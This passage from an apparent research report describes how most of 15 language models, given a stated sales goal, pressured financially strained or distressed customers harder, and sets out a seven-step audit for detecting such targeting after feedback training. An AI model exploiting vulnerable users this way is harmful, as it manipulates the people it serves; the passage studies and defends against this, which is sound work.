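When given an openly stated sales goal, the nine open-source models put more pressure on customers under financial strain (by 10.4 points) and customers in distress (by 6.7 points). Customers who said they knew little about the subject got slightly less pressure than those who said they knew a lot. Of all 15 models, 12 exploited distress or financial strain. But such targeting is avoidable, since GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the sales goal and GPT-5.4-mini put less pressure on customers who were short of money than on the others.

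The targeting here came from a business's instructions, not from training on user feedback, so it doesn't replicate the 2024 result. But an auditor could use the same method to study feedback training by comparing the model before and after that training, instead of with and without a sales goal. If the model gave harmful replies to one version of a user 2% of the time and to the other 10% of the time, an auditor would need roughly 135 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

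The auditor also needs a reliable way to recognise harm. Jiang and colleagues found that general-purpose language models could distinguish exploitative from ordinary sales pressure with at most 62% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. Even these missed 14–30% of the exploitation aimed at vulnerable customers, compared with 3–16% for the matched customers. This may be because sympathetic and exploitative replies often use the same words.

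### An audit by user group

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who trains on user feedback.

1. **Keep the evidence.** Save the model from before feedback training, along with the conversations, ratings and any notes or memories that the model saw about each user.
2. **Sample by group.** Take a similar number of conversations from each group, defined by signs of vulnerability, by topic and by how people rate. Users who often approve of replies that an independent judge considers harmful deserve a group of their own.
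3. **Search for unexpected cues.** Nobody would think to list favourite colour as a risk factor. Try to predict from the prompts alone which replies a judge will flag, and examine any personal trait that helps the prediction.
4. **Pair the prompts.** Change one trait at a time, generate several replies to each version, and calculate targeting relative to the saved model. Include conversations of several turns, because users may reveal themselves only in later messages.
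5. **Read conversations from training.** Start with those that users rated highly and a judge flagged, then add a random sample that the judge passed. Have people read them, with the user's messages as well as the replies.
6. **Check what happened to the user.** In the booking setting, each discouraging remark might sound reasonable, but a fall in completed bookings after tool errors would show the pattern.
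7. **Report each group separately.** Give the rate of harmful replies and the sample size for every group, and let the worst result hold up a release even if the average is good.

Auditors have to count harmful replies rather than every reply that differs between users. Someone in a crisis, for example, should get a different answer from someone who is calm, and a model that treated both alike could fail them. The people rating the replies also shouldn't know which version of the model wrote each one.

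The fifth step is hard for outsiders because normally only the developer has the training conversations. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could detect the overt harm in the therapy and politics settings, but only if it was given conversations like those used in training. An outside auditor can still run paired prompts, but without the training data has to guess which traits matter.

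Sorting people by vulnerability also raises privacy problems, because the labels are sensitive and a developer could misuse them. Sharma and colleagues had software classify the conversations, and researchers read only summaries of groups of similar ones. Their initial screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the severity ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels, so someone still has to check individual cases before relying on such ratings to clear a model.
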